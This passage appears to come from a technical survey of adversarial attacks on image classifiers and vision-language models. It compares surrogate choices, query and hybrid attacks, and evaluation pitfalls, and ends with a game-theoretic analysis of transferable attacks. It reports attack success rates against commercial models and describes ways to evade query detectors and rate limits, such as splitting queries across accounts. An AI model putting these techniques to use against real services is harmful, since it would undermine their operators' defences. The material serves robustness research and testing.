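The adversarially trained surrogate produces stronger attacks against both kinds of target. The surrogate-choice game defined by this table has a pure equilibrium in which the attacker uses an adversarially trained surrogate and the defender uses an ordinary model. The defender's best choice is the opposite of the one on CIFAR-10 in the study by Fenaux and colleagues. Clean accuracy again explains the defender's choice, because attacks from the adversarially trained surrogate cut the accuracy of both kinds of target by just over 51 points, and the ordinary targets started out 14 points more accurate.

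Against ordinary targets, the robust surrogate produced stronger attacks in 27 of the 32 pairs of architectures. In three of the five exceptions, the surrogate and target came from the same family. For example, attacks from an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced an ordinary DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.45%, while attacks from a robust DenseNet-121 reduced it to 11.95%. If the attacker knows the target's family, an ordinary surrogate from that family may be the better choice.

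*Defense That Attacks* attributes the advantage to robust models' use of recognisable object parts, such as an ostrich's head and legs, while ordinary models rely more on texture. This explanation is less secure than the measured transfer rates because it rests on maps of which pixels influenced the models' answers on example images.

### Weaknesses shared within families of defences

If robust models learn similar features, breaking one defence may help to break others built on the same principle. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They used plain projected gradient descent, adapted for randomised defences, so that any transfer would come from the defences rather than a clever attack. The perturbation budget was mainly 4/255.

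Their subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", is too strong for adversarially trained classifiers. An attack on one of four such classifiers fooled the others only 5.8% of the time on average. Even with full access, the attack succeeded only 14.2% to 42.0% of the time, so part of that limited success did transfer. But the absolute risk at this budget is small, and similar to what Fenaux and colleagues found with different models. At 16/255, the average transfer rate rose to 37.2%.

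The evidence is stronger for purifiers, which clean an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Some blur or compress the image, and others use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove noise. An attack on the classifier alone succeeded against DiffPure, a diffusion-based system, 6.0% of the time. When the attacker put a different, simpler diffusion purifier in front of the surrogate classifier, the success rate rose to 63.6%. The average success rate over eight purifiers was 79.5%.

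However, the surrogate and target systems in this experiment used exactly the same classifier behind the purifier, so the attacker knew most of the target system and had a very narrow hypothesis class. Wang and colleagues argue that sharing the classifier doesn't make transfer inevitable, because attacks made on a surrogate with a simple averaging filter fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. This shows that the choice of purifier matters, but it is little evidence of how well attacks would transfer if the attacker had to guess the classifier too.

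A similar test compared systems that answer questions about images and differed only in their image encoder. Attacks on the ordinary encoder almost never worked on three robust ones. Attacks on one robust encoder, FARE, fooled another, SimCLIP, 11.6% of the time, while direct attacks on SimCLIP succeeded 12.8% of the time. Transfer was probably easier because the encoders shared an architecture and the rest of the system was the same.

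### Why the results differ

The studies disagree mainly about ordinary targets. Fenaux and colleagues found that a defended surrogate is much worse for attacking them, while *Defense That Attacks* found it somewhat better. Both used untargeted attacks, so the attacker's objective can't explain the difference.

The perturbation budget probably explains part of it, because Fenaux and colleagues used 4/255 on ImageNet and *Defense That Attacks* used 16/255. Wang and colleagues argue that untargeted tests at 16/255 overstate transfer, since a large perturbation can spoil an image for any model. In their test at that budget, plain gradient descent on a robust Swin-B, a transformer, fooled ordinary targets 78.5% of the time on average. But the same attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled only 6.2% of the other ordinary targets, so the size of the perturbation alone can't explain the higher rate.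 General damage to the image also can't easily explain the targeted results of Springer and colleagues, because the target had to give one particular wrong label.

A small budget doesn't always reverse the ranking either, since on ImageNette the adversarially trained surrogate was already ahead at 4/255. The strength of the surrogate's training is therefore probably a second cause. *Defense That Attacks* trained its models at 2/255, and the resulting ResNet-50 lost 78% of its correct answers under a direct attack at 4/255. The robust ResNet-50 that Wang and colleagues used lost 32% at the same budget, though on easier images. If the RobustBench surrogates that Fenaux and colleagues used are similarly robust, they may be past the point where more robustness helps against ordinary targets.

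The comparisons also differ in their surrogates' architectures. *Defense That Attacks* compared two versions of each architecture. Fenaux and colleagues generally used the undefended surrogates chosen by each attack's inventors, which may have favoured the undefended side. Separating these causes would require training one architecture at several adversarial training strengths and attacking the same two groups of targets from each version at 4/255 and 16/255. Zhang and colleagues ran part of this experiment on ordinary targets and found that the best training strength depended on both the dataset and the attack budget.

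### When the target's training is unknown

A tester in this position should craft the attack at least twice, once on an ordinary surrogate and once on a strongly robust one, and report each error rate alongside the clean error rate. A low success rate from an ordinary surrogate alone is poor evidence of robustness. On CIFAR-10, a tester who used only an ordinary surrogate would have missed about four fifths of the errors that VNI-FGSM can add to defended targets.

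If the tester can submit only one version of each image, the choice depends on how likely the target is to be defended. In the ImageNet game, the defender's equilibrium probability of leaving the target undefended is 21.53%, which is also the attacker's break-even point. An attacker who thinks the target is more likely than this to be undefended does better with the undefended surrogate. At even odds, that surrogate gives an expected error rate of 44.1%, compared with 35.6% for the defended one. The break-even point for the same attack on CIFAR-10 is 19.8%.

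The equilibrium mixture is the safest choice for a claim that must hold for both defended and undefended targets, but it raises the worst case only from 34.84% to 36.07% compared with always using the defended surrogate. It also loses most of the attack's strength against undefended models. Reporting the results for each kind of target separately is usually more informative.

A slightly robust surrogate is worth adding as a third option, especially for targeted attacks or a budget of 16/255. A surrogate made smooth without adversarial training is also worth adding. If the target might use a purifier, at least one surrogate should have a purifier too. The tester can compare these options on held-out models, both ordinary and defended, at the budget used in the final claim.

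## Comparing with attacks that query the target

A tester who is allowed to send the target even a few images doesn't have to guess whether it is defended, because the target's outputs show which perturbations work and the attack can be adapted to them. With enough queries, the best of these attacks fool an undefended image classifier on nearly every photograph, so they are a useful baseline for attacks that make no queries. If a no-query attack fails on a photograph and a query attack succeeds within the same perturbation budget, the target wasn't robust on that photograph, and the no-query attack failed only for lack of information.

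### How query attacks work

If the target returns a score for every label, the attacker can compute the margin $m(x)$, the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The attack has succeeded once the margin is negative, and until then each query shows whether the last change lowered it.

One way to lower the margin is to estimate its gradient. The attacker moves the image a small distance $\mu$ in a random direction $u$, asks for the scores again and computes

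$$\frac{m(x+\mu u)-m(x)}{\mu}\,u.$$

Averaging this over many directions gives an approximate gradient, and the attacker steps against it. Measuring the gradient one input value at a time would take about 150,000 queries per step for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so researchers have worked largely on finding a few good directions.

Square Attack uses random search, which needs no gradients. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) describes the attack in detail. It begins by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour value shifted up or down by the full perturbation budget. It then proposes new shifts for a square at a random position and keeps them only if the margin falls. Convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to square patches. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reviews 164 attacks and concludes that gradient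 estimation tends to be better for finding the smallest possible perturbation, while search tends to be better when the budget is fixed.

When a target returns only a label, the attacker can't measure progress until that label changes. A label-only attack therefore usually starts from an image that the target already misclassifies as the attacker wants. For a targeted attack, this can be a real picture of the chosen class. The attacker moves the image towards the original photograph in steps that preserve the wrong label, until it is within the perturbation budget or the queries run out. This is much slower than an attack that uses all the scores. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeds 20% of the time after 10,000 queries, by which point attacks with all the scores succeed almost every time.

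Commercial services are often in between and return scores for a few likely labels. Only one of the works in the review includes an attack designed for this case. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a target that returns only the top label's score, and allowed 100,000 queries for a targeted attack. A label-only attack, which ignores that score, still usually did better. Existing attacks don't always use extra feedback well, even though it should help an attacker.

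### Letting surrogates choose the queries

A hybrid attack uses both surrogates and queries. The simplest kind runs a transfer attack first and queries the target only about the images that attack fails on. With four surrogates available, Suya and colleagues built one of this kind from Square Attack and compared it with ODS-RGF, a more elaborate hybrid that uses surrogate gradients to choose directions for estimating the target's gradient.

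| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer first, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF had looked strong because its inventors compared it with a Square Attack that didn't use the surrogates. The last row also allows a rough estimate of how often the transfer attack succeeded alone. If the images left over after that attack took as many queries as an average image, they made up only about 5% of the total, since 5% of 2,317 is 116. The transfer attack alone would have succeeded on the other 95%. Most of the reduction in queries clearly comes from images that needed no search.

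Surrogates can also guide the search. *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) describes an attack in which the attacker computes the gradient of a surrogate's loss at the current image, tries a step of fixed length along it, and keeps the step if the target's scores get worse for the right label. If they don't, the attacker tries the same step backwards, and then another surrogate. When every surrogate has failed, the attacker gives the labels random weights and follows the gradient of a surrogate's weighted scores. For Inception-v3, this fallback searches a space of 1,000 dimensions instead of 268,203.

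The comparison used 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per target. The attacks were untargeted and limited to 10,000 queries per photograph. The perturbation budget limited the Euclidean distance from the original image. Spread evenly over an image, it would change each pixel value by about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The single surrogate was a ResNet-152, and the set of four surrogates contained VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2.

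| Target | Median queries, one surrogate | Success, one surrogate | Without the fallback, one surrogate | Without the fallback, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 6 | 99.90% | 58.55% | 98.65% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 99.85% | 75.90% | 96.50% |
| Inception-v3 | 18 | 98.60% | 38.25% | 80.20% |

The last two columns aren't no-query success rates, because the attack still used the target's outputs to decide which steps to keep. But they show how much success depends on the surrogate's family. With ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, the method does best on ResNet-50, a closely related model. The set of four surrogates includes models related to VGG-16 and ResNet-50 but none related to Inception-v3, which remains the hardest target.

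*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) also weights a list of surrogates, but it sets the weights using the real target's responses, whereas the multiplicative weights method has an imagined opponent shift weight towards the surrogates that resist the attack. In the 2022 method, the attacker starts with equal weights, crafts a perturbation against the weighted loss and tests it on the target. If it fails, the attacker picks one surrogate and crafts two new perturbations, one with that surrogate's weight slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered. The attacker then tests both on the target and keeps the better one.

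With 20 surrogates, the search has only 20 dimensions. Targeted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time with about 3 queries per image, and untargeted ones more than 99% of the time with 1 or 2. The first query is an ordinary transfer attack with equal weights, so an average close to 1 means that transfer alone was enough for most images. The perturbations usually fooled every surrogate whatever the weights were, but only some weights fooled the target. The surrogates and targets came from the same public library of ImageNet models, which made the task easier. Against Google's commercial image service, a harder target, the untargeted attack succeeded 91% of the time with an average of 2.9 queries.

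An attacker without pretrained surrogates can train them on the target's outputs. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Query Attack by Multi-Identity Surrogates*, used several such surrogates in two roles. The attacker generates an adversarial example with each surrogate, scores the examples with all of them, and sends only the most promising one to the target. The target's output becomes new training data. On a CIFAR-10 network, this took 9.5 queries per image on average, compared with 70.0 for Square Attack. The average depends on attacking many images together. For the paper's example of 9,500 images, the total is about 90,000 queries, and an attacker with a single photograph couldn't spread the queries over other images.

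### The price of having no access

Queries change the order of moves. A querying attacker replies to an opponent they can study, while a no-query attacker has to commit blind. The price of having no access is the difference between the losses that the two inflict on the same target, with the same images and perturbation budget. If queries are unlimited and both attackers play as well as they can, the price for a target $f$ is

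$$P(f)=\max_{g\in\mathcal G_\epsilon}V(f,g)-V(f,g^*),$$

where $g^*$ is the optimal blind attack from the game. The price can't be negative, since a querying attacker could ignore the answers and play $g^*$. It also has an upper limit. The blind attack inflicts at least the value $v$ on every member of the hypothesis class, so $P(f)$ is at most the target's worst-case loss minus $v$.

The three-point example shows both extremes. An attacker who knows that the target is $f_1$ gets an error rate of 1, and the blind coin flip gets 3/4, so the price is 1/4. Now let the target draw $f_1$ with probability $q\ge\tfrac12$ and $f_2$ otherwise. An attacker who has learned $q$ moves every input at 0 to the side where $f_1$ is wrong and gets an error rate of $\tfrac12+\tfrac12q$. The coin flip still gets 3/4, which leaves a price of

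$$P=\tfrac12\big(q-\tfrac12\big).$$

This falls from 1/4 at $q=1$ to zero at $q=\tfrac12$, the defender's optimal mixture. Against that mixture, queries are worth nothing.

The result assumes that the attacker can learn the mixture from queries, but not which classifier is drawn. On the input $+1$, $f_1$ outputs $-1$ and $f_2$ outputs $+1$. If the service draws one classifier and keeps it for the whole session, the attacker can identify it with a single query at $+1$ and bring the error rate back to 1. If the service draws again for every input, the attacker can learn from many queries that each output occurs half the time, but learns nothing about the next draw. A defender who relies on randomness therefore has to draw again for every query, including the last.

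A querying attacker doesn't need to randomize its moves because, as Meunier and colleagues point out, some best response to any given classifier or mixture moves each input to one fixed place. A blind attacker may need to randomize.

With real models, nobody knows the best possible success rate with or without queries, and the number of queries is limited. A tester can measure $S(k)$, the success rate after at most $k$ queries, and report $S(k)-S(0)$ as the estimated gain from $k$ queries. This estimate can be too high if the no-query attack is weak, and too low or even negative if the query attack is weak.

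### Commercial models that describe images

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) tested an attack called VISTA on commercial models that answer questions about images. The attacker wants the model to describe a different image of the attacker's choice. VISTA covers 40 regions of the photograph in turn with a grey square, asks a model three questions about each version, and works out from the answers which regions matter. This takes 121 queries, including one about the untouched photograph. VISTA then crafts the perturbation on eight surrogate encoders and concentrates it on those regions.

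Either the target itself or Qwen3-VL, an open model that the attacker runs locally, can answer the 121 questions. If Qwen3-VL answers them, the target receives no queries before the finished image. The table gives success rates on 100 image pairs with a budget of 16/255. M-Attack and FOA-Attack are earlier no-query methods that use surrogate ensembles. AttackVLM is an older hybrid. According to *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), it starts a gradient-free search from images optimised on surrogates.

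| Attack | Queries the target? | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, hybrid version | Yes | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| M-Attack | No | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | No | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA, questions to Qwen3-VL | No | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, questions to the target | Yes, 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

The success rates of the two versions of VISTA differ by 4 to 6 percentage points, and their confidence intervals overlap for every model. Over all 300 attempts, the rate rises from 79.3% with one version to 84.0% with the other. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about three points, so the true difference could be zero or around ten points.

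The older results would have given very different estimates of how much querying the target helps. Comparing the querying version of VISTA with FOA-Attack suggests a 50-point advantage on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but most of that gap disappears once the no-query attacker sends the same queries to an open model. With AttackVLM as the query attack, querying scores lower than not querying on all three targets. AttackVLM had only one surrogate encoder, and its search may be a poor fit for these models.

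VISTA also limits its queries to deciding where the perturbation goes. All the gradients come from surrogates, and the attacker never tests a half-finished perturbation on the target. A query attack that did so effectively might reveal a larger disadvantage to attacking without queries. It would probably need many queries, since *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) reports that query attacks on models that combine images and text usually do, and that they usually search over changes to both.

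The choice of surrogate can affect an attack's success more than 121 queries to the target can. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) tests a no-query attack on four models that match images with captions, using each in turn as the surrogate for the other three. Average success ranges from 47.48% to 71.05% depending on the surrogate, a spread of almost 24 points. The task is different, so this spread isn't strictly comparable with the effect of 121 queries, but a tester with one badly chosen surrogate could easily attribute poor results to the lack of access to the target rather than to the surrogate.

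### No direct comparison for game-trained attacks

Nobody seems to have compared a game-trained attack with query attacks under equal conditions. In their main experiments, Bose and colleagues compared AEG only with other transfer attacks, and they mention hybrids only as related work. BMAT's tests also measured its gain over other transfer attacks.

For some targets, the published error rates still limit how much querying could add. AEG reached error rates between 80.2% and 97.5% on undefended CIFAR-10 networks, so even a perfect query attack could add at most about 3 to 20 points. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, AEG reached 21.6%, so the limit is about 78 points, which is too loose to be useful. A strong attack using the target's own gradients would give a tighter limit, because a query attacker can at best estimate those gradients.

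Subtracting success rates from different papers does not reliably show how much an attacker loses by not querying the target. The hybrid attack by Lord and colleagues succeeds 99.9% of the time on VGG-16. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a momentum attack crafted on ResNet-50 succeeds 57.9% of the time against the same architecture, and GRA, a stronger attack, succeeds 84.6% of the time. These rates are 42 and 15 points lower than the hybrid's, but neither difference means much because the two studies used different surrogates, images and ways of measuring the perturbation. In their survey, Mahmood and Rathbun give the general rule that success rates from two papers are comparable only if the attackers had the same knowledge and worked under the same constraints.

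### What a fair test has to hold fixed

An experiment that would settle the question would fix the targets, the images, the perturbation budget and a set of surrogates. The game-trained attack, the ordinary transfer attacks and the hybrids would all use the same surrogates. The experiment would report success after 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, with untargeted and targeted attacks in separate tables. Results for the no-query attacks would appear at zero queries.

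A curve like this is more informative than an average number of queries. Lord and colleagues report no averages, because a few very difficult images can dominate them. For example, the hybrid's average of 117 in the first table above probably describes no actual image, since most needed one query and the rest may have needed thousands.

Each attack also needs sensible settings. Lord and colleagues found that much of the apparent advantage of ODS-RGF over an older method came from different default parameters. When they ran the older method with ODS-RGF's defaults, its median query count on ResNet-50 fell from 62 to 16, compared with 33 for ODS-RGF.

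#### Running the no-query attack for long enough

Researchers usually stop transfer attacks after a fixed number of steps, often 10 for untargeted attacks and 40 for targeted ones. Suya and colleagues instead let targeted attacks on a DenseNet-201 run for 30 minutes per batch of images. The success rate of one, a momentum attack that also resizes the image at random, rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. Even then it took less time than 40 steps of a slower method. A tester who stopped at 40 steps would have overstated the drop in success rate from having no access to the target by around 60 percentage points.

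Neither the surrogate's predictions nor its loss is a reliable signal of when to stop an attack. The attacks fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success on the target kept rising for much longer. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success peaked after about ten steps even though the surrogate's loss kept growing. A tester does better to choose the number of steps using held-out models. Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at equal running time, because a step of one attack can take several times as long as a step of another.

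#### The budget and the meaning of success

Differences between attacks are harder to see when the perturbation budget is large. In the experiments of Suya and colleagues, almost every attack on ordinary models approached 100% success when the budget was large enough, but success could fall below 60% when they halved it to 8/255. The success rate of VISTA's querying version drops sharply when the budget shrinks.

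| Budget | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | at most 5% |
| 16/255 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

In their study of shared vulnerabilities, Wang and colleagues recommend an untargeted test at 4/255 as the main measure, alongside a targeted test at 16/255. Both make it harder for an attack to succeed merely by degrading the image. They advise against relying on targeted attacks at 4/255, where almost every method scores close to zero, so the results can't be used to compare methods.

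When models answer in sentences, an attack's success rate also depends on how success is defined. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared the target's description of the attacked image with its description of the chosen image and counted a similarity score of 0.3 or more as a success. The querying version's success rates are 97%, 85% and 70% at that threshold, 69%, 59% and 31% at 0.5, and 45%, 40% and 11% at 0.7. Human judges agreed with the 0.3 threshold on 93.7% of the no-query results, so it isn't arbitrary. But success rates from studies that use different thresholds can't be compared directly.

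Errors that the target would make without an attack can also inflate the success rate. The benchmark defines this rate as the share of attacked images that the target misclassifies. For its adversarially trained target, the rate is 40.0% under the one-step attack and 49.7% under GRA, although GRA is far stronger against other targets. The attack may not have caused many of those errors. The study of shared vulnerabilities avoids this problem by using only images that every system in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack, but these images are probably easier to classify than average.

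#### Unrelated surrogates and defended targets

Transfer attacks and hybrids both look better than they would against an unknown commercial system when the surrogates come from the target's family or from the same library of pretrained models. Shared training data has a similar effect. Suya and colleagues found no attack designed for what may be the most common real situation, where an attacker has plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's. A fair test should therefore include at least one target whose architecture and training data are unlike those of any surrogate.

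The average success rate should exclude the surrogate. The benchmark's overall figure for each attack covers 13 models, including the ResNet-50 on which the attack was crafted. Across all 13, the one-step attack averages 30.3% and the plain iterated attack 27.7%. Without the ResNet-50, the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%. The iterated attack fools the ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, and including that result hides most of the attack's disadvantage on the other twelve models.

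Success rates also vary widely with the type of target. The next table gives rates from the same benchmark, all with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. HGD, like DiffPure, cleans the image before classifying it.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | HGD | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 5.9% | 8.7% |
| Momentum | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 17.9% | 13.3% |
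| GRA | 84.6% | 46.3% | 70.9% | 73.6% | 41.3% |

The momentum attack, which makes no queries, does respectably against VGG-16 but is almost useless against ViT. GRA does about three times as well against ViT from the same surrogate. A comparison with query attacks should therefore include a strong transfer attack, because otherwise the measured disadvantage of making no queries will mostly reflect the weakness of the baseline.

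For defended targets, the difference in success rates can be misleading by itself. If a direct attack with full access succeeds only 15% of the time, the difference can't exceed 15 points, however badly the no-query attack does. The study of shared vulnerabilities therefore also divides the transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same target. If an attack transfers to this target 6% of the time, the ratio is 0.4, so an attacker without queries succeeds 40% as often as one with full access. Reporting both the difference and the ratio lets readers tell whether a low transfer rate comes from a robust target or a poor surrogate.

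#### Counting the cost of the surrogate

Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks*, query the target only while training a generator, which learns to produce images close to the target's decision boundaries. To attack a new photograph, they look for the nearest generated image with a different label and check that it is within the budget. This step needs no queries, but the attack still depends on those made during training.

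If training takes $T$ queries and each of $N$ images takes $k$ more, the total is $T+Nk$. A surrogate that needs 2,000 training queries and none afterwards uses fewer queries than a hybrid that needs 117 per image once there are at least 18 images. Compared with an attack that needs 6 per image, it uses fewer once there are at least 334. The attack that uses fewer queries may still succeed less often, so the success rate should be reported with the total.

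The comparison should also include computing time. The ensemble search of Cai and colleagues uses very few queries, but it has to craft a new perturbation on 20 networks for each query. Almost all of AEG's computation happens during training, so it suits an attacker with many photographs and a strict query limit. An attacker who has one photograph and can send ten queries would almost certainly do better with a hybrid.

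### Rate limits and query detection

Those limits determine which part of the curve is relevant. Suya and colleagues give three reasons a real attacker may have few queries: the service restricts how many a customer can send, each query costs money, and the attacker wants to avoid suspicion.

Suppose a service allows 100 queries a day. Square Attack without surrogates would need about 23 days for an average image. The hybrid that starts with a transfer attack would finish most images on the first day, though perhaps one in 20 would take weeks. The limit would barely slow the ensemble search. Rate limits therefore work mainly against attackers who lack useful surrogates.

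Returning only labels instead of full scores has a similar weakness. It cuts the success of ordinary query attacks at 10,000 queries from nearly 100% to 20%, but Cai and colleagues used their surrogates to achieve over 90% targeted success against label-only targets in fewer than 3 queries.

A service can also look for traces of an attack. Most query attacks send long runs of nearly identical images, which ordinary customers have little reason to do. Blacklight, a 2022 defence cited by *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), is meant specifically for query attacks. Any detector that compares new images with earlier ones should easily spot VISTA's querying version, which sends 40 copies of one photograph, each with a grey square in a different place, and sends each copy three times.

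An attacker can respond in several ways. They can divide the queries among many accounts, which works only if the service compares images within each account and not across accounts. They can use the queries to train a surrogate on images unrelated to the final target photograph, so that no long run of near-copies appears. They can ask an open model the questions instead, which lowered VISTA's results by only 4 to 6 points. They can also ask fewer questions. In the version that consults Qwen3-VL, using one of the three questions reduced the number of queries from 121 to 41 and still gave success rates of 87%, 74% and 57% on the three commercial models.

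Detection also has a drawback for the defender, because some ordinary customers send runs of near-copies, such as a photographer who uploads a burst of similar pictures or a company that checks frames from a fixed camera. A detector strict enough to stop a hybrid attack with six queries would block some of these customers. Query counts don't measure this tradeoff, so an evaluation of a detector should report both its false alarms on ordinary traffic and the success rate of an attacker who knows how it works.

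The number of queries a tester should allow depends on where the model runs. If malware has to get past a company's filter and its author never sees the filter's answers, the relevant figure is $S(0)$. If the model runs on the attacker's own computer inside an encrypted enclave, the parameters are hidden but nobody limits or watches the queries, so the tester should let the query attack run until its success rate stops rising.

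## Whether more computing power guarantees a transferable attack

An attacker with unlimited queries can look for a separate weakness in each target. Without queries, the attacker needs one attack that works on any model the target might be, and such an attack might not exist even if every possible model has some weakness. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025, revised 2026) ask when a weakness in every model implies a single attack that works on all of them. For classification, they find that it does if the attacker has roughly the square of the defenders' computing power. For tasks with many right answers, they construct a counterexample in which the attacker has slightly less than that.

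### What counts as an attack and as a defence

In their games, Bose and colleagues restrict the target to a hypothesis class, such as all networks of one architecture. Gluch and colleagues instead restrict its computing power. Each player in their game is a circuit of logic gates, and its size is the number of gates. A defender can use any model and any training method, as long as training and answering fit within the size limit. Both players know what kind of task they face and can draw labelled examples, but neither knows the exact rule behind the labels.

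Their attacker has no perturbation budget and can submit any input at all, but the inputs have to look natural. The defender labels each input and can also flag it as suspicious. A transferable attack, which is a stricter notion than a transfer attack, has to meet two conditions against every defender up to a given size:

- the defender mislabels at least a share $c$ of the attacker's inputs;
- the defender's flag rates on the attacker's inputs and on natural inputs differ by less than $d$.

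Each condition is easy to meet alone. An attacker can always avoid standing out by forwarding natural inputs, and can usually cause errors by sending bizarre ones.

An adversarial defence consists of a model with a low error rate on natural inputs and a rule for flagging inputs. The attacker sees the model and the rule, but not a private random string that the rule uses. For every attacker up to a given size, either the model must label most of the attacker's inputs correctly, or the rule must flag them at a noticeably different rate than it flags natural inputs.

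The absence of a transferable attack does not guarantee a defence. It means that each attack fails against some defender, possibly a different one each time, whereas a defence has to withstand every attack. For example, the matching game with two models and two perturbations has neither a perturbation that fools both models nor a model that resists both perturbations. Mixed strategies close this gap, both here and in the proof for classification.

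### The proof for classification

The proof sets up a zero-sum game between small attackers and small defenders. Leaving out a small margin for approximation, the payoff to the defender $B$ against the attacker $A$ is

$$M(A,B)=\frac{\Pr[B\text{ labels the input from }A\text{ correctly}]}{1-c}+\frac{\text{flag gap}}{d}.$$

The flag gap is how much more often the defender $B$ flags inputs from $A$ than natural ones. $B$ can reverse all its flags, so its best gap is never negative. There are only finitely many circuits of a given size, so the ordinary minimax theorem shows that the game has a value, without the convexity conditions that complicate the perturbation games.

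If the value is below 1, the attacker has a mixed strategy that keeps the sum below 1 against every small defender. Since neither term has to be negative, each must be below 1 separately. The defender's accuracy is therefore below $1-c$ and its flag gap is below $d$, so the mixed strategy is a transferable attack.

If the value is at least 1, the defender has a mixed strategy $B^*$ that keeps the sum at or above 1, again up to a small margin. This doesn't immediately give a defence, because the defender has to publish a model. Gluch and colleagues publish an ordinary trained classifier $f$ and use $B^*$ only to flag inputs. A private coin, tossed once during training, decides whether the defence flags inputs that $B^*$ would flag or inputs that $B^*$ and $f$ label differently.

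For example, suppose training has a 1% chance of failing and otherwise produces a classifier $f$ with less than 1% error, and let $c=0.1$ and $d=0.01$. One possible attacker forwards natural inputs, which leaves no flag gap, so $B^*$ must get its whole payoff from correct labels. With the margins used in the proof, $B^*$ errs on at most 10.9% of natural inputs. Counting failed training as error, $f$ errs on at most 2%, so the two disagree on at most 12.9% of natural inputs.

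If $B^*$ doesn't flag an attack's inputs at an unusual rate, it must label at least 88.2% of them correctly to reach its payoff. If $f$ were wrong on more than about 25% of these inputs, it would disagree with $B^*$ more than 12.9% of the time, and the second check would reveal the attack. So either $f$'s error rate under attack is below about 25%, or one of the checks shows a difference, which the coin halves on average.

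The attackers in the game cannot see $f$, but an attacker who faces the defence can, so the proof still has to connect the two cases. A blind attacker can run the same training procedure, obtain a surrogate classifier from the same distribution as $f$, and attack that. This makes the attacker larger only by the size of the training procedure, so the game already includes such attackers.

### Where the quadratic advantage comes from

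An optimal mixed strategy might choose among exponentially many circuits, and a player that contained all of them would be far too large. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, solved this problem in 1994. They showed that in a game with payoffs between 0 and 1, each player can get within $\varepsilon$ of the value by choosing uniformly from a list of

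$$k\ge\frac{\ln N}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

moves, where $N$ is the number of moves available to the opponent.

The proof uses a list of $k$ moves drawn at random from an optimal mixed strategy. Against any particular reply, the chance that the list's average payoff is worse than the game's value by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$. When $k$ exceeds the bound, this chance is less than $1/N$, so the expected number of replies that make the average this much worse is less than one. Some list must therefore have no such reply. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, 346 moves are enough against a thousand replies, and 691 against a million.

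In the game between attackers and defenders, the number of circuits with $s$ gates grows roughly as $e^{s\log s}$, ignoring constants in the exponent. The list therefore needs about $s\log s$ circuits of $s$ gates each, so the combined player has a little more than $s^2$ gates. If $S$ is the size of the larger party, the theorem covers opponents with about $\sqrt S/\log S$ gates. For every classification task that a circuit of roughly that size can learn, there is either an attack that beats all such defenders or a defence that withstands all such attackers, with size proportional to $S$ in either case.

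*On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* proves that, in general, lists of moves can't be shorter than this by more than a constant factor. A smaller advantage would therefore require an argument that uses a property specific to games between circuits.

If inputs don't have to look natural, an attack can require far fewer resources. Lipton and Young consider a fixed yes-or-no problem on inputs of $n$ bits, where $n$ is large. They prove that if $s$ is at least $27n$ times smaller than the size of the smallest circuit that solves the problem without error, a single list of $9s$ inputs makes every circuit of size $s$ err on at least a sixth of the list. The list takes only about $9sn$ bits because it consists of inputs, whereas the attackers in the later game are whole circuits because they have to learn from examples what a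 natural input looks like.

Gluch and colleagues call their mixture of attackers the theoretical counterpart of ensemble attacks. The resemblance is loose, because an ensemble attack usually combines several models to craft one perturbation, while this mixture picks one of many attackers at random.

### How much the theorem promises

Ignoring constants and logarithms, a transferable attack on every defender with a million gates may need a trillion gates. The owner of a commercial model usually has more computing power than the people attacking it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee them a transferable attack. Even if a small attacker can break each defence the owner could build, the single attack that the theorem provides against all of them may be as large as the owner's defence.

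The guaranteed rates are also modest. In the example with 1% training error, the theorem guarantees either an attack that causes at least 10% errors with a flag gap below one percentage point, or a defence that keeps errors under attack below 25% unless the flag gap is at least 0.005 percentage points. A gap of 0.005 points would count as detection, but noticing it could take millions of inputs. With two labels, a defender who guesses at random is wrong only half the time, so no attack can guarantee more than 50% errors.

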